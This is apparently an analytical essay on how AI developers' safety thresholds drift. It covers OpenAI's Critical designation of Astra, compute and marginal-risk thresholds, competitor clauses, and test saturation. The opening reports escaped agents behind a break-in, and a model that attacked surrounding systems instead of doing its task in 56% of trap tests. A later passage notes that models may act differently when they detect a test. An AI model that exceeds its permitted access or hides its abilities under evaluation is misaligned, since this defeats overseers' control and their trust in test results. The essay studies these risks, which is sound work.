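The evidence about safeguards was narrower. Before any separate filters were applied, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps based on the Hugging Face break-in, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation that the escaped agents had been running. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task in 56% of these tests, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI designed these tests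 around an accident it already knew about, so they can't rule out other kinds of unauthorised action.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release. AFP reported that the rollout began on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities. According to Fortune (2026), this group included the American government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might slow or stop other users' legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

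On 5 November OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed for finding and exploiting security flaws. It rated this model Critical as well, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. CNA reported that OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The counts show more breadth than the evidence published for Astra in September, but because researchers were working with the model, the counts alone don't show what it can do unaided.

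### The rule that development must halt

When a model is at Critical, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI could end the halt by specifying safeguards it had not yet built, although a separate passage requires working safeguards during development. The framework doesn't define "further development", which could mean all work on that model, all work on similar models, or only training that makes them more capable.

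The 2023 version was clearer. It applied to the model in question and exempted work that made that model safer. It also included a hypothetical case in which staff expect a model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity within six months, and OpenAI stops training it until safeguards bring its grade back to high or lower.

The next table shows what OpenAI did in 2026. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good results.

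| Date | What OpenAI had stopped | What went ahead | Safeguards it had described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra work that fell short of the new security controls | Astra work that met them | Isolated test environments, limited network access, stronger protection of weights, monitoring |
| 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run; many Astra tasks | Smaller training runs and tests | Stronger isolation, monitoring of every token, deadlines for handling alerts |
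| 1 September | Some small experimental runs | The large run, since 28 August; preparations for release | Protection against misuse and against the model's own unauthorised actions |

OpenAI can argue that it kept the rule, because it had described its safeguards by 1 September, when it formally found Astra to be Critical. On this reading, the company never had a Critical model without specified safeguards.

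That argument has two weaknesses. OpenAI decides when to make the finding, so it could always wait until its safeguards are ready. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* also says that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Applying the same practice to the halt would have required OpenAI to stop all further development of Astra on 7 August, but it stopped only the work that didn't meet its new controls.

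It is also doubtful whether OpenAI ever specified a Critical standard. The 2025 framework has an appendix for High that lists security controls, possible safeguards and ways to test them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, noted that the company had not yet specified its responses to the Critical thresholds. The posts of August and September 2026 describe many measures for Astra but don't list requirements that every Critical model must meet. They also don't state what result would have been too poor for release, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would still have released Astra if it had refused 80% of the forbidden requests instead of 91.5%.

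OpenAI did not amend the rule either. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It designated Astra two weeks after announcing that the framework would evolve, and had still not published an update.

In effect, OpenAI replaced the rule without changing its text. The written rule requires development to stop until a standard exists, but in August OpenAI let each piece of work continue if it met stricter controls. This approach may be sensible, since a complete halt could also have delayed safety research, which OpenAI moved to its new secure systems first. But none of its three posts about Astra mentions the required halt, so the company never explained why a partial pause was enough.

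The measures still cost OpenAI money, and it told Fortune that they had delayed Astra's release by some weeks. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping". Later in September, OpenAI came closer to stopping. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, but does not attribute the pause to the Critical rule. OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when the model needed more time to meet its safety standards.

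OpenAI eased the requirements that apply when a model reaches the Critical threshold, then declared that Astra had reached it. It did not raise the capability threshold to avoid that declaration. This fits Karnofsky's argument that companies report crossings more readily when the consequences are bearable. Whether the change was threshold drift depends on how much risk remained while the work continued, and OpenAI has published no estimate of that risk.

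### A scale with no higher level

The framework has no level above Critical, so Astra and GPT-6 Cyber have the same grade, although OpenAI built Astra for general use and GPT-6 Cyber specially for finding and exploiting flaws. Any stronger successor will also be Critical. OpenAI distinguishes the two models by who may use them, but that is a poor measure of how much more dangerous one is than the other.

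Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 criminals try to use a model each year and its safeguards stop 99% of them. The other ten each attack 100 well-protected systems. If the model can break into 30 of every 100, the criminals succeed 300 times a year. With the same safeguards, a later model that can break into 90 of every 100 would let them succeed 900 times. The risk would triple, but no threshold would separate the two models because both are Critical.

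OpenAI's framework might still catch this. For each release it reviews, the Safety Advisory Group has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it is supposed to consider the model's level of capability. But the framework applies to releases that might reach a threshold "whose corresponding risks are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report". Once a report covers Critical, OpenAI could argue that a stronger model needs no new review. That would be a strained reading, because the framework's examples of what it covers also include every frontier model that the company plans to release, but adding a level above Critical would remove the doubt.

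Because the scale had only two levels, OpenAI's models reached the top sooner. OpenAI treated its models as High from February 2026, and they reached Critical, the top level, seven months later. Restoring the low and medium levels would help compare weaker models, as Zvi wanted, but wouldn't distinguish between models above Critical.

OpenAI could add a level above Critical, but its staff would be writing it with Astra and GPT-6 Cyber already in use and perhaps with early results from the next model. They would know much more than OpenAI did when it wrote the 2023 levels, and could describe real abilities instead of guessing. They would also know which wording would allow OpenAI to release its next product. A level just above that product's test results could look reasonable to an outsider who hasn't seen them. As with risk estimates, it would help to set the level before testing the next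 model or to leave the choice to outsiders.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by December 2026, so its April 2025 thresholds still stand. On 18 November OpenAI described new practices, including safety cases and training frontier models without live internet access. These practices may make the company's work safer, but they don't define a level beyond Critical. Later that month OpenAI proposed shared industry standards with successive capability thresholds, but didn't specify where those thresholds should be set.

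The *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same gap. Its highest tier for cyber attacks, Tier 3, has almost exactly the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* counts harm as severe above 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower bar than the Preparedness Framework sets. OpenAI uses the same capability threshold for very different amounts of harm, so it is unlikely to have derived that threshold from a precise limit on risk.

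Astra meets the description of Tier 3, and the published version of the governance framework has no Tier 4. The European Code of Practice, however, calls for a tier that the developer's model has not reached. The published version is a summary, so the full document may already contain a higher tier. If it doesn't, OpenAI will need to add one, and its rules require it to publish its reasons for a material change within 30 days.

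## Thresholds set relative to other models

Anthropic changed its thresholds by rewriting them, and OpenAI eased its Critical rule by departing from the text. A threshold can also change without being rewritten if it is defined relative to the rest of the field, such as the largest model yet trained, the help other models already give, or rivals' safeguards. Such a rule adjusts as the field changes, but it can also produce threshold drift.

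### Compute thresholds as they age

A fixed compute threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, covers more models every year because training compute keeps rising. For frontier models, it has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by 2028. The higher figure appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and in an American export rule that the Trump administration has since abandoned.

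Kumar and Manning began with the total computation that the world will devote to AI. Past training runs suggested growth of 6.3-fold a year, and another forecast suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced a central estimate of 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of this computation would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. Data from 2017 to 2023 showed how developers divide training compute between large and small models. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They then ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

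| Year | All models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | All models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above each fixed threshold grows by more each year. In the median forecast, 32 models cross 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028. Kumar and Manning warn that this could strain regulators and burden a growing number of developers. Some of these models would fall outside European law because their developers won't offer them in Europe.

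The early figures fit the forecast. The forecast's database, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, listed 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and the forecasting method gave 23. By April 2025 there were roughly 30, plus two above 10^26. The method also reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 to within its 90% intervals, but this is a weak test because it was fitted to data from those years. The count for the end of 2026 will be a better test, although new models tend to enter the database some months late.

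A fixed compute threshold also misses a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic estimates that better algorithms make training 2.8 times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that first requires 10^26 FLOP will require only 10^25 about two and a quarter years later, and a developer could soon build it below the European threshold. A regulator who checked only records of training compute could also have missed the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models. According to The Indian Express, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and attributes most of it to AI's contribution to research.

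Changing the threshold can't solve both problems. Raising it would spare regulators some work but miss dangerous models that are more efficient, and lowering it would catch those models along with many harmless ones.

The alternative is to tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. In one version Kumar and Manning describe, a regulator would identify the largest existing model every three months. Developers would have extra duties for any new model trained with at least a tenth of that model's compute. The median number of models covered each year hardly changes, as the last column of the table shows.

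That stability follows largely from their assumptions, as a rough calculation shows. The number of models near the frontier is about

(share of training compute spent near the frontier) ÷ (largest model's share × average size relative to the largest)

= 0.9 ÷ (0.16 × 0.39) ≈ 14

The 0.16 is the midpoint of the assumed range for the largest model's share of all training compute. The 0.39 is the average relative size if models are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between a tenth of the largest and the largest. Total compute does not appear in the formula, so its growth has no effect. But the formula would give about five models if the largest run took half of all training compute, and 46 if it took 5%. The actual counts were 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. A regulator with a fixed number of staff could still handle such a range more easily than 165 models and a rising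 count.

A model does not become safer because a larger one exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, covers a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If one company then trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 FLOP for every company and would no longer cover a new model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the earlier model could help a novice make a pathogen, the new one can too, and a year of improvements in algorithms probably makes it more capable.

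Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. The largest models are the most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before, and defenders have had the least time to prepare for them. This is a good reason for regulators to examine those models first, but it doesn't justify exempting a smaller model with known dangerous abilities. Regulators could instead keep a fixed compute threshold with light duties, as Kumar and Manning suggest for less risky models, and add heavier duties near the frontier. They would still need a capability test to find dangerous models below the fixed threshold.

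### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Capability thresholds can also depend on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. Suppose anyone can download a model that gives competent help with a certain cyberattack. A company that puts strict filters on an equally capable model will prevent few attacks, because attackers can use the downloadable one, and the filters will hinder honest security staff. Since safeguards are meant to prevent harm, it seems reasonable to ask how much harm they would prevent.

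This argument is sound for a single decision if nothing else changes. It causes problems when every developer uses it in turn, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Take an invented series of ten releases by several developers. Each adds 10% to the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack that the last release left behind. Every developer's policy allows a release that adds up to 15%, so all ten models pass. If the risk was 1 in 10,000 at the start, it ends at

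0.0001 × 1.1^10 ≈ 0.00026

The risk is now 2.6 times as high, though no single step looked large. Each step also adds more risk than the last. The first release adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk and the tenth adds more than twice as much, yet both count as 10% increases. If the public would have accepted a total yearly risk of at most 2 in 10,000, the eighth release would have exceeded that limit without breaking any developer's policy.

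The method can also fail with just two models. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and either model would allow a small group to carry out an attack. Withdrawing only one model would change nothing, so each has a marginal risk of zero, even though withdrawing both would make the attack impossible. Neither model would reach the "critical" level in Meta's 2025 framework, since neither would *uniquely* enable the attack.

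Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But a developer can influence what its rivals build, and Amodei concedes that a company at the front of the field also accelerates it. A leading developer may therefore help to create the models whose risks it later counts as unavoidable.

One solution is to use a baseline from a set date. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a team would "otherwise" need a rare specialist, and a footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. In the invented series, a developer might compare every model with the starting risk and allow an increase of at most 50%. The fifth release would then fail, because it would bring the total increase to 61%.

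A baseline fixed at a particular date keeps small increases from going uncounted, but it gets harder to use over time. Evaluators who run an uplift trial in 2026 can't easily give the comparison group the tools of 2023, because search engines now offer AI answers. The baseline also ignores real changes in what attackers can get elsewhere. Anthropic's example avoids the worst of this problem because it concerns what a model can do, so the company can still consider the models of 2026 when it decides how to respond.

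Another repair is to cap the cumulative total. With a limit of 2 in 10,000, the first seven releases in the series could go ahead and the eighth could not. This is the only one of the three repairs that directly limits the total risk to the public. But someone must estimate the risk from every developer's models and divide up the remaining allowance. The eighth model might be the safest of all and still have to wait because the first seven had used up nearly all of the allowance. A company could cap the risk from its own models alone, but if it had made two of the ten releases, it could stay well within that cap while the total grew. An effective cap therefore requires a regulator or an industry-wide agreement, as well as better risk estimates than anyone has today.

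A developer can adopt the third repair alone, by reporting overall and marginal risk separately. In the series, the tenth developer would have to report that its model adds 10% and also that the risk is now 2.6 times what it was. Anthropic promises something close to this. Its Risk Reports must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company adds little to the total. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by its small contribution, it must also explain:

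- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it sees in continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the marginal argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

These rules make the argument harder to use quietly, but Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether the marginal argument played a major part. Its reports also only have to discuss changes in safeguards since the previous report. To learn whether ten small changes had added up to a large one, a reader would have to compare all the reports. Anthropic could fix this with little effort by stating in every report how the current risk compares with the risk on one fixed date, even if only as a rough range.

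### Clauses about competitors

Some frameworks go further and make the developer's safeguards depend on those of its rivals. Anthropic's policy has three such clauses, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has one. Google made a vaguer statement of this kind in the February 2025 version of its framework.

| Developer | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | It must show that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
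| Anthropic | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can show that the risk is contained | It must match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed |
| Anthropic | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It must make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but need not delay |
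| OpenAI | Another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards if this doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk, it announces the change, and it stays more protective than that developer |
| Google | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | It may not adopt all of its own recommended ones |

OpenAI's clause allows it to weaken its safeguards, while Anthropic's clauses oblige it to strengthen them. But the two companies start with different levels of safeguards, so this difference doesn't by itself make Anthropic's policy stricter. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards and let the company lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. The new policy begins with weaker ones and raises them if competitors do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

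The two policies might lead to the same result if everyone knew exactly what their rivals were doing, but when the evidence is poor, the new policy favours weaker safeguards than the old one did. Under the old policy, Anthropic needed a reason to believe that a competitor was careless before it could lower its safeguards. Now it must match its competitors only if it has strong evidence that all the relevant ones are careful, and it expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a clause applies.

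The clauses also don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all its competitors have strong protections, so neither of the clauses that require a delay applies. Mathur reports that the leading American developers are often only months apart, so the first clause probably doesn't require Anthropic to delay, even after its November announcement about automated research. Anthropic also may not have a "highly capable" model yet. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, that it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain. The clause also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but the announcement doesn't identify the future models it relies on or give a date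 for them.

OpenAI's permission to lower its safeguards has better limits than Anthropic's old escape clause. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has released such a system, and it can't lower its safeguards to that developer's level. However, one of the conditions is a judgement of marginal risk. As poorly safeguarded systems become more common, OpenAI's safeguards make less difference to the total risk, and it becomes easier to argue that lowering them does no meaningful harm.

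The European Code of Practice lets a developer skip some of the required work, including evaluation by independent outsiders, if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The reference model must usually have already gone through the Code's full assessment and been found to pose acceptable risk. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards to make the comparison, which is much easier if the developer built that model itself. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks and must not introduce materially different dangers.

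The model in the invented series that added 10% to the risk should not pass this test. A developer also can't easily build a chain in which every model is almost as safe as the last, since a model that skipped part of the assessment would not normally qualify as a reference. The provision does not limit the number of similar models, though. Suppose ten companies each offer a model whose filters stop a given attacker 99% of the time, and that the filters fail independently (both assumptions are invented). An attacker who tries all ten has a chance of

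1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.10

of getting past at least one. Each model is as safe as the reference, but the attacker's chance is ten times as high.

### When rivals pull each other down or up

Two developers with clauses like OpenAI's should not lead each other to weaken their safeguards if both can measure those safeguards accurately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each blocks 90% of attackers. Neither has a careless rival, so neither may weaken its filters. If a third company releases a similar model that blocks only 50%, both may drop to just above 50%, since each must stay more protective than the weakest developer.

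Errors can make this much worse. Suppose each developer underestimates the other's filters by five percentage points and treats that gap as a failure to keep comparable safeguards. The first developer believes the second blocks 85% of attackers, so it lowers its own rate to 86%. The second then believes the first blocks 81% and lowers its rate to 82%. After ten moves, the second developer blocks only 50%, although neither meant to start a race and no third company was involved. OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation, which should prevent this if rivals disclose enough to make confirmation possible.

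Clauses like Anthropic's second one carry a different danger. If two developers each promise to strengthen their safeguards once the other has, both can wait indefinitely without breaking their promises. They can also both keep strong safeguards once they have them, since neither then has a reason to weaken them. The outcome depends on whether one developer strengthens its safeguards first or a law requires both to do so together.

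Because the clause requires all competitors to have strong protections, its upward pull weakens further as the field grows. If, again for illustration, each competitor has an 80% chance of having strong protections, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 33% with five competitors and 11% with ten. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train models at the largest scales, so a clause that depends on every competitor may rarely apply. Anthropic could reduce this problem by promising to match most of its serious competitors.

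Its third clause avoids the problem because a single competitor can trigger it. If another company finds a better filter, Anthropic should try to match it, and if that company had the same clause, each would try to match the other's improvements. Williams and Freund value the clause for this reason and would like other developers to copy it. But it applies only after somebody has introduced a safeguard, so it does little for measures so expensive that nobody has tried them.

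Amodei thinks developers already have a reason to go first. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice "almost without fail". He calls this a race to the top, and believes it works better when a company leads the field, though it also works to some extent when the company is behind. The mechanism is plausible, but his evidence is his own impression, and his company profits from the strategy.

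Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into two races, one for better safeguards and one for superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's safeguards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the first race makes up for the second. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can also get others to improve their safeguards, which gives it less reason to lead, but he answers that a leader has more influence. Nobody has measured that extra influence or compared it with the harm from faster progress, so his argument doesn't settle how close to the front a careful company should be.

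The events of late 2026 are some evidence for an upward pull. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, though Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump did not. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Amodei notes that a White House accord later advocated similar steps for the whole industry. In November, OpenAI wrote that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, even though this slowed its releases. But it described these changes as following the Hugging Face break-in. Alarm at the break-in could have led both companies to act this way without either responding to the other's safeguards.

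## Measuring successive models on the same scale

A threshold can move even when its wording and baseline stay fixed, because testing changes. Models may become too capable for a test to measure, and evaluators may find faults in the test, replace it, or learn to get better answers out of the same model.

A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that their scores no longer show which model is stronger. Anthropic's quick biology tests are saturated, so the company can no longer use them to rule out that a model has reached its weapons threshold. OpenAI built a new cyber test after Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. A score of 60% on the new test does not necessarily mean the same ability as 60% on the old one.

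### One model, several time horizons

METR's time horizons are a well-documented example. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person.

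In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the models' time horizons. GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models had not changed. If a regulator had set a threshold at three hours, GPT-5 would have been below it in December, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and above it in January, at roughly three and a half hours.

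In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the curves it fits to each model's results, which show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An unnecessary term had made all the curves too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier models less, so the mistake had also exaggerated the progress between them.

The same post shows how much the result for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, depends on reasonable choices.

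| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 h |
| Rough correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, better results on easy tasks oddly lower the estimate. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the estimate, and METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve's far end. METR suspects that the estimate fell on private tasks because a handful of public tasks happened to suit this model. Training on the public tasks could also explain the fall, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

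Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's published range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To bracket a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model can solve and tasks it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In February, METR (2026) had already described its enlarged task collection as "nearly saturated". In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A developer with a 20-hour threshold would then have had no reliable way to tell whether a model had crossed it.

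In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The new tasks extend the range of measurement, but an hour on the new scale may not equal an hour on the old one.

### Equating an old test with a new one

Examination boards have this problem every year, since one year's paper may be harder than the last. They deal with it by equating, which means finding the score on the new test that stands for the same ability as a given score on the old one. A common tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models that places each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. Psychologists call the questions items. In the simplest version,

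chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds half the time. Take an invented test on which every item has difficulty 0 and the cut score is 60%. Turning the formula around gives the ability that this cut score stands for:

ability = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

The right-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

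Now suppose models outgrow the test, and evaluators write new items of difficulty 2. A model with ability 0.41 has the following chance on each:

1 / (1 + exp(−(0.41 − 2))) = 0.17

The equivalent cut score is therefore 17%. If the evaluators keep the 60% set in the policy, a model needs an ability of 2.41 to reach it, which is 2 units above the old threshold. A model just below the new threshold would have scored about 92% on the old test, far above the old cut score of 60%.

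Evaluators don't know in advance how difficult the new items are. To find out, they need results from the same models on both the old and new items. They can keep some old items in the new test as anchors, or run older models on the new items. The table shows three older models, again with invented scores.

| Model | Score on old items | Score on new items | Log-odds, old | Log-odds, new | Difference |
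|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.9% | 4.7% | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| B | 50.0% | 11.9% | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| C | 73.1% | 26.9% | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The models' scores fall by 22, 38 and 46 percentage points, but each falls by 2 in log-odds. The new items are therefore 2 log-odds units harder, which lets the evaluators calculate the 17%.

Real results would scatter around these values. If a model gets about half of 20 anchor items right, the estimate of its ability is uncertain by roughly 0.9 either way at 95% confidence, which is nearly half the shift the evaluators want to measure. With 200 items, the uncertainty falls to about 0.3.

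Leaked test items distort the result. If model C had seen the old items in training and scored 90% on them, its difference would be 3.2. Evaluators who relied on C alone would set the new cut score at 6%, which is too strict. If the new items had leaked instead, they would look easier than they are, and the cut score would be too high. Comparing several models helps, because the difference for a model that trained on leaked items will not match the others, unless all of them trained on the same leaked text.

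Equating also fails when the new test measures a different skill. If the old items require written plans and the new ones require laboratory work, one model might score 1 unit lower on the new test and another 4 units lower. No single conversion then fits both, so the developer has to derive a new cut score from its risk model, as it did for the old test.

Evaluators need to link the two tests before the old one saturates. A model that gets everything right or everything wrong has no finite log-odds, so evaluators can't use it to link the tests. Developers also have to keep older models available, which costs little compared with training them.

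METR's calculation has almost the same form as the formula above. Ability is the logarithm of the model's time horizon, difficulty is the logarithm of the time humans take, and each model also has its own slope, which sets how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. When METR compared different curves, a version with one slope for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. That supports the simple formula as a working approximation, at least for software tasks.

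METR compares results from its old and new task collections mostly by using the time tasks take people, since a task that takes a person two hours should be equally hard for a model in either collection. If that were exactly true, adding tasks would change the estimates only by chance. The margins of error are wide, so some of January's changes may be due to chance, but METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model.

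### Combining many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI introduced in 2025, applies item response theory to whole benchmarks. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and each model an ability, choosing the values that best fit all the scores together. The index can compare two models that weren't run on the same benchmarks. If an old model and a middle one share one benchmark, and the middle one shares another with a new model, the index can place all three on one scale. The index is therefore less dependent on any single test, and Epoch can add harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate.

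METR used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the company's progress had sped up 1.9-fold. The estimate depends on which models are included. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites a figure of at least 1.5 from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model. The figure reaches 1.9 only when the latest internal models are included. A reader who had only the public models' scores could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. An outside evaluator without the internal scores could therefore have reached a different view of whether Anthropic was near its threshold.

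METR's broader estimate, which also drew on other evidence, was a twofold increase, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that this estimate applies to the kinds of tasks that are easy to measure.

An index like this has no natural unit either. To say that progress has doubled, we have to assume that ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down. That assumption comes from the shape of the fitted curve. If the curve stretched the upper part of the scale by 30%, a true speed-up of 1.5 would look like 1.95. A rule that depends on a doubling, such as Anthropic's, needs to specify the version of the index as well as the number.

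### What repeated failure rules out

Developers often want to show that a model *can't* do something. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task ten times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)^10. Evaluators working at 95% confidence can reject only the values of *p* that make this chance smaller than 5%, so the highest rate that survives is

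*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

The model might still succeed about one time in four. After 100 attempts without a success, the upper limit on its success rate falls to 3%, and it takes about 300 to reach 1%. Even 1% may be too high if the attacker can keep trying, because 100 independent attempts at that rate give a 63% chance of at least one success.

Under Anthropic's 2023 autonomy rule, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail the task 35% of the time.

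Repeating a few tasks also gives evaluators less information than running many different ones. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose evaluators run five tasks six times each and see 30 failures. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the model's success rate would be 9.5%. But if the model either always or never solves each task, the 30 failures amount to only five observations, and the model could still be able to solve 45% of all such tasks.

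These calculations assume that the model uses its abilities as fully in the test as it would for an attacker, but models may behave differently when they detect a test. They also assume that the evaluators used tools as good as the attacker's. More attempts won't correct the results if either assumption is false.

### Human baselines, budgets and judgement

METR's professionals average about five years of relevant experience. They get the same instructions as the models and have not worked on the project before. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a capable newcomer two hours, and someone who knew the code might need much less.

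These times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where it has no measured time, it uses estimates, and 80% of those fall within a factor of four. In the January collection, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Because of this noise, the tasks listed as longest are also likely to have overestimated lengths, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One of the main researchers behind METR's original paper warned in a METR note (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

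Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons measured on benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in real research, partly because tests favour tasks that a computer can mark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives this some support. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, at about twelve hours. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the tasks, the models and the ways of estimating human time differ. A threshold stated in hours therefore needs to specify which tasks it covers and whose working time it uses.

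Elicitation needs the same care as the tasks. METR first tries a new model on a small separate set of tasks, where it chooses the software that gives the model its tools and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. Then it runs the main set six times, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. If a later model gets higher limits, part of its gain comes from them. As an invented example, suppose last year's model solved 40% of tasks on a budget of $100 each, and this year's solves 60% on $1,000 each. If last year's model reaches 55% when evaluators also give it $1,000 per task, about three quarters of the apparent gain came from the larger budget.

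Testing models on a fixed budget makes their results comparable but can understate the danger from a model that makes good use of a larger budget. Evaluators can report both a fixed-budget result, for comparison with earlier models, and a best-effort result, for deciding whether the model has reached the threshold.

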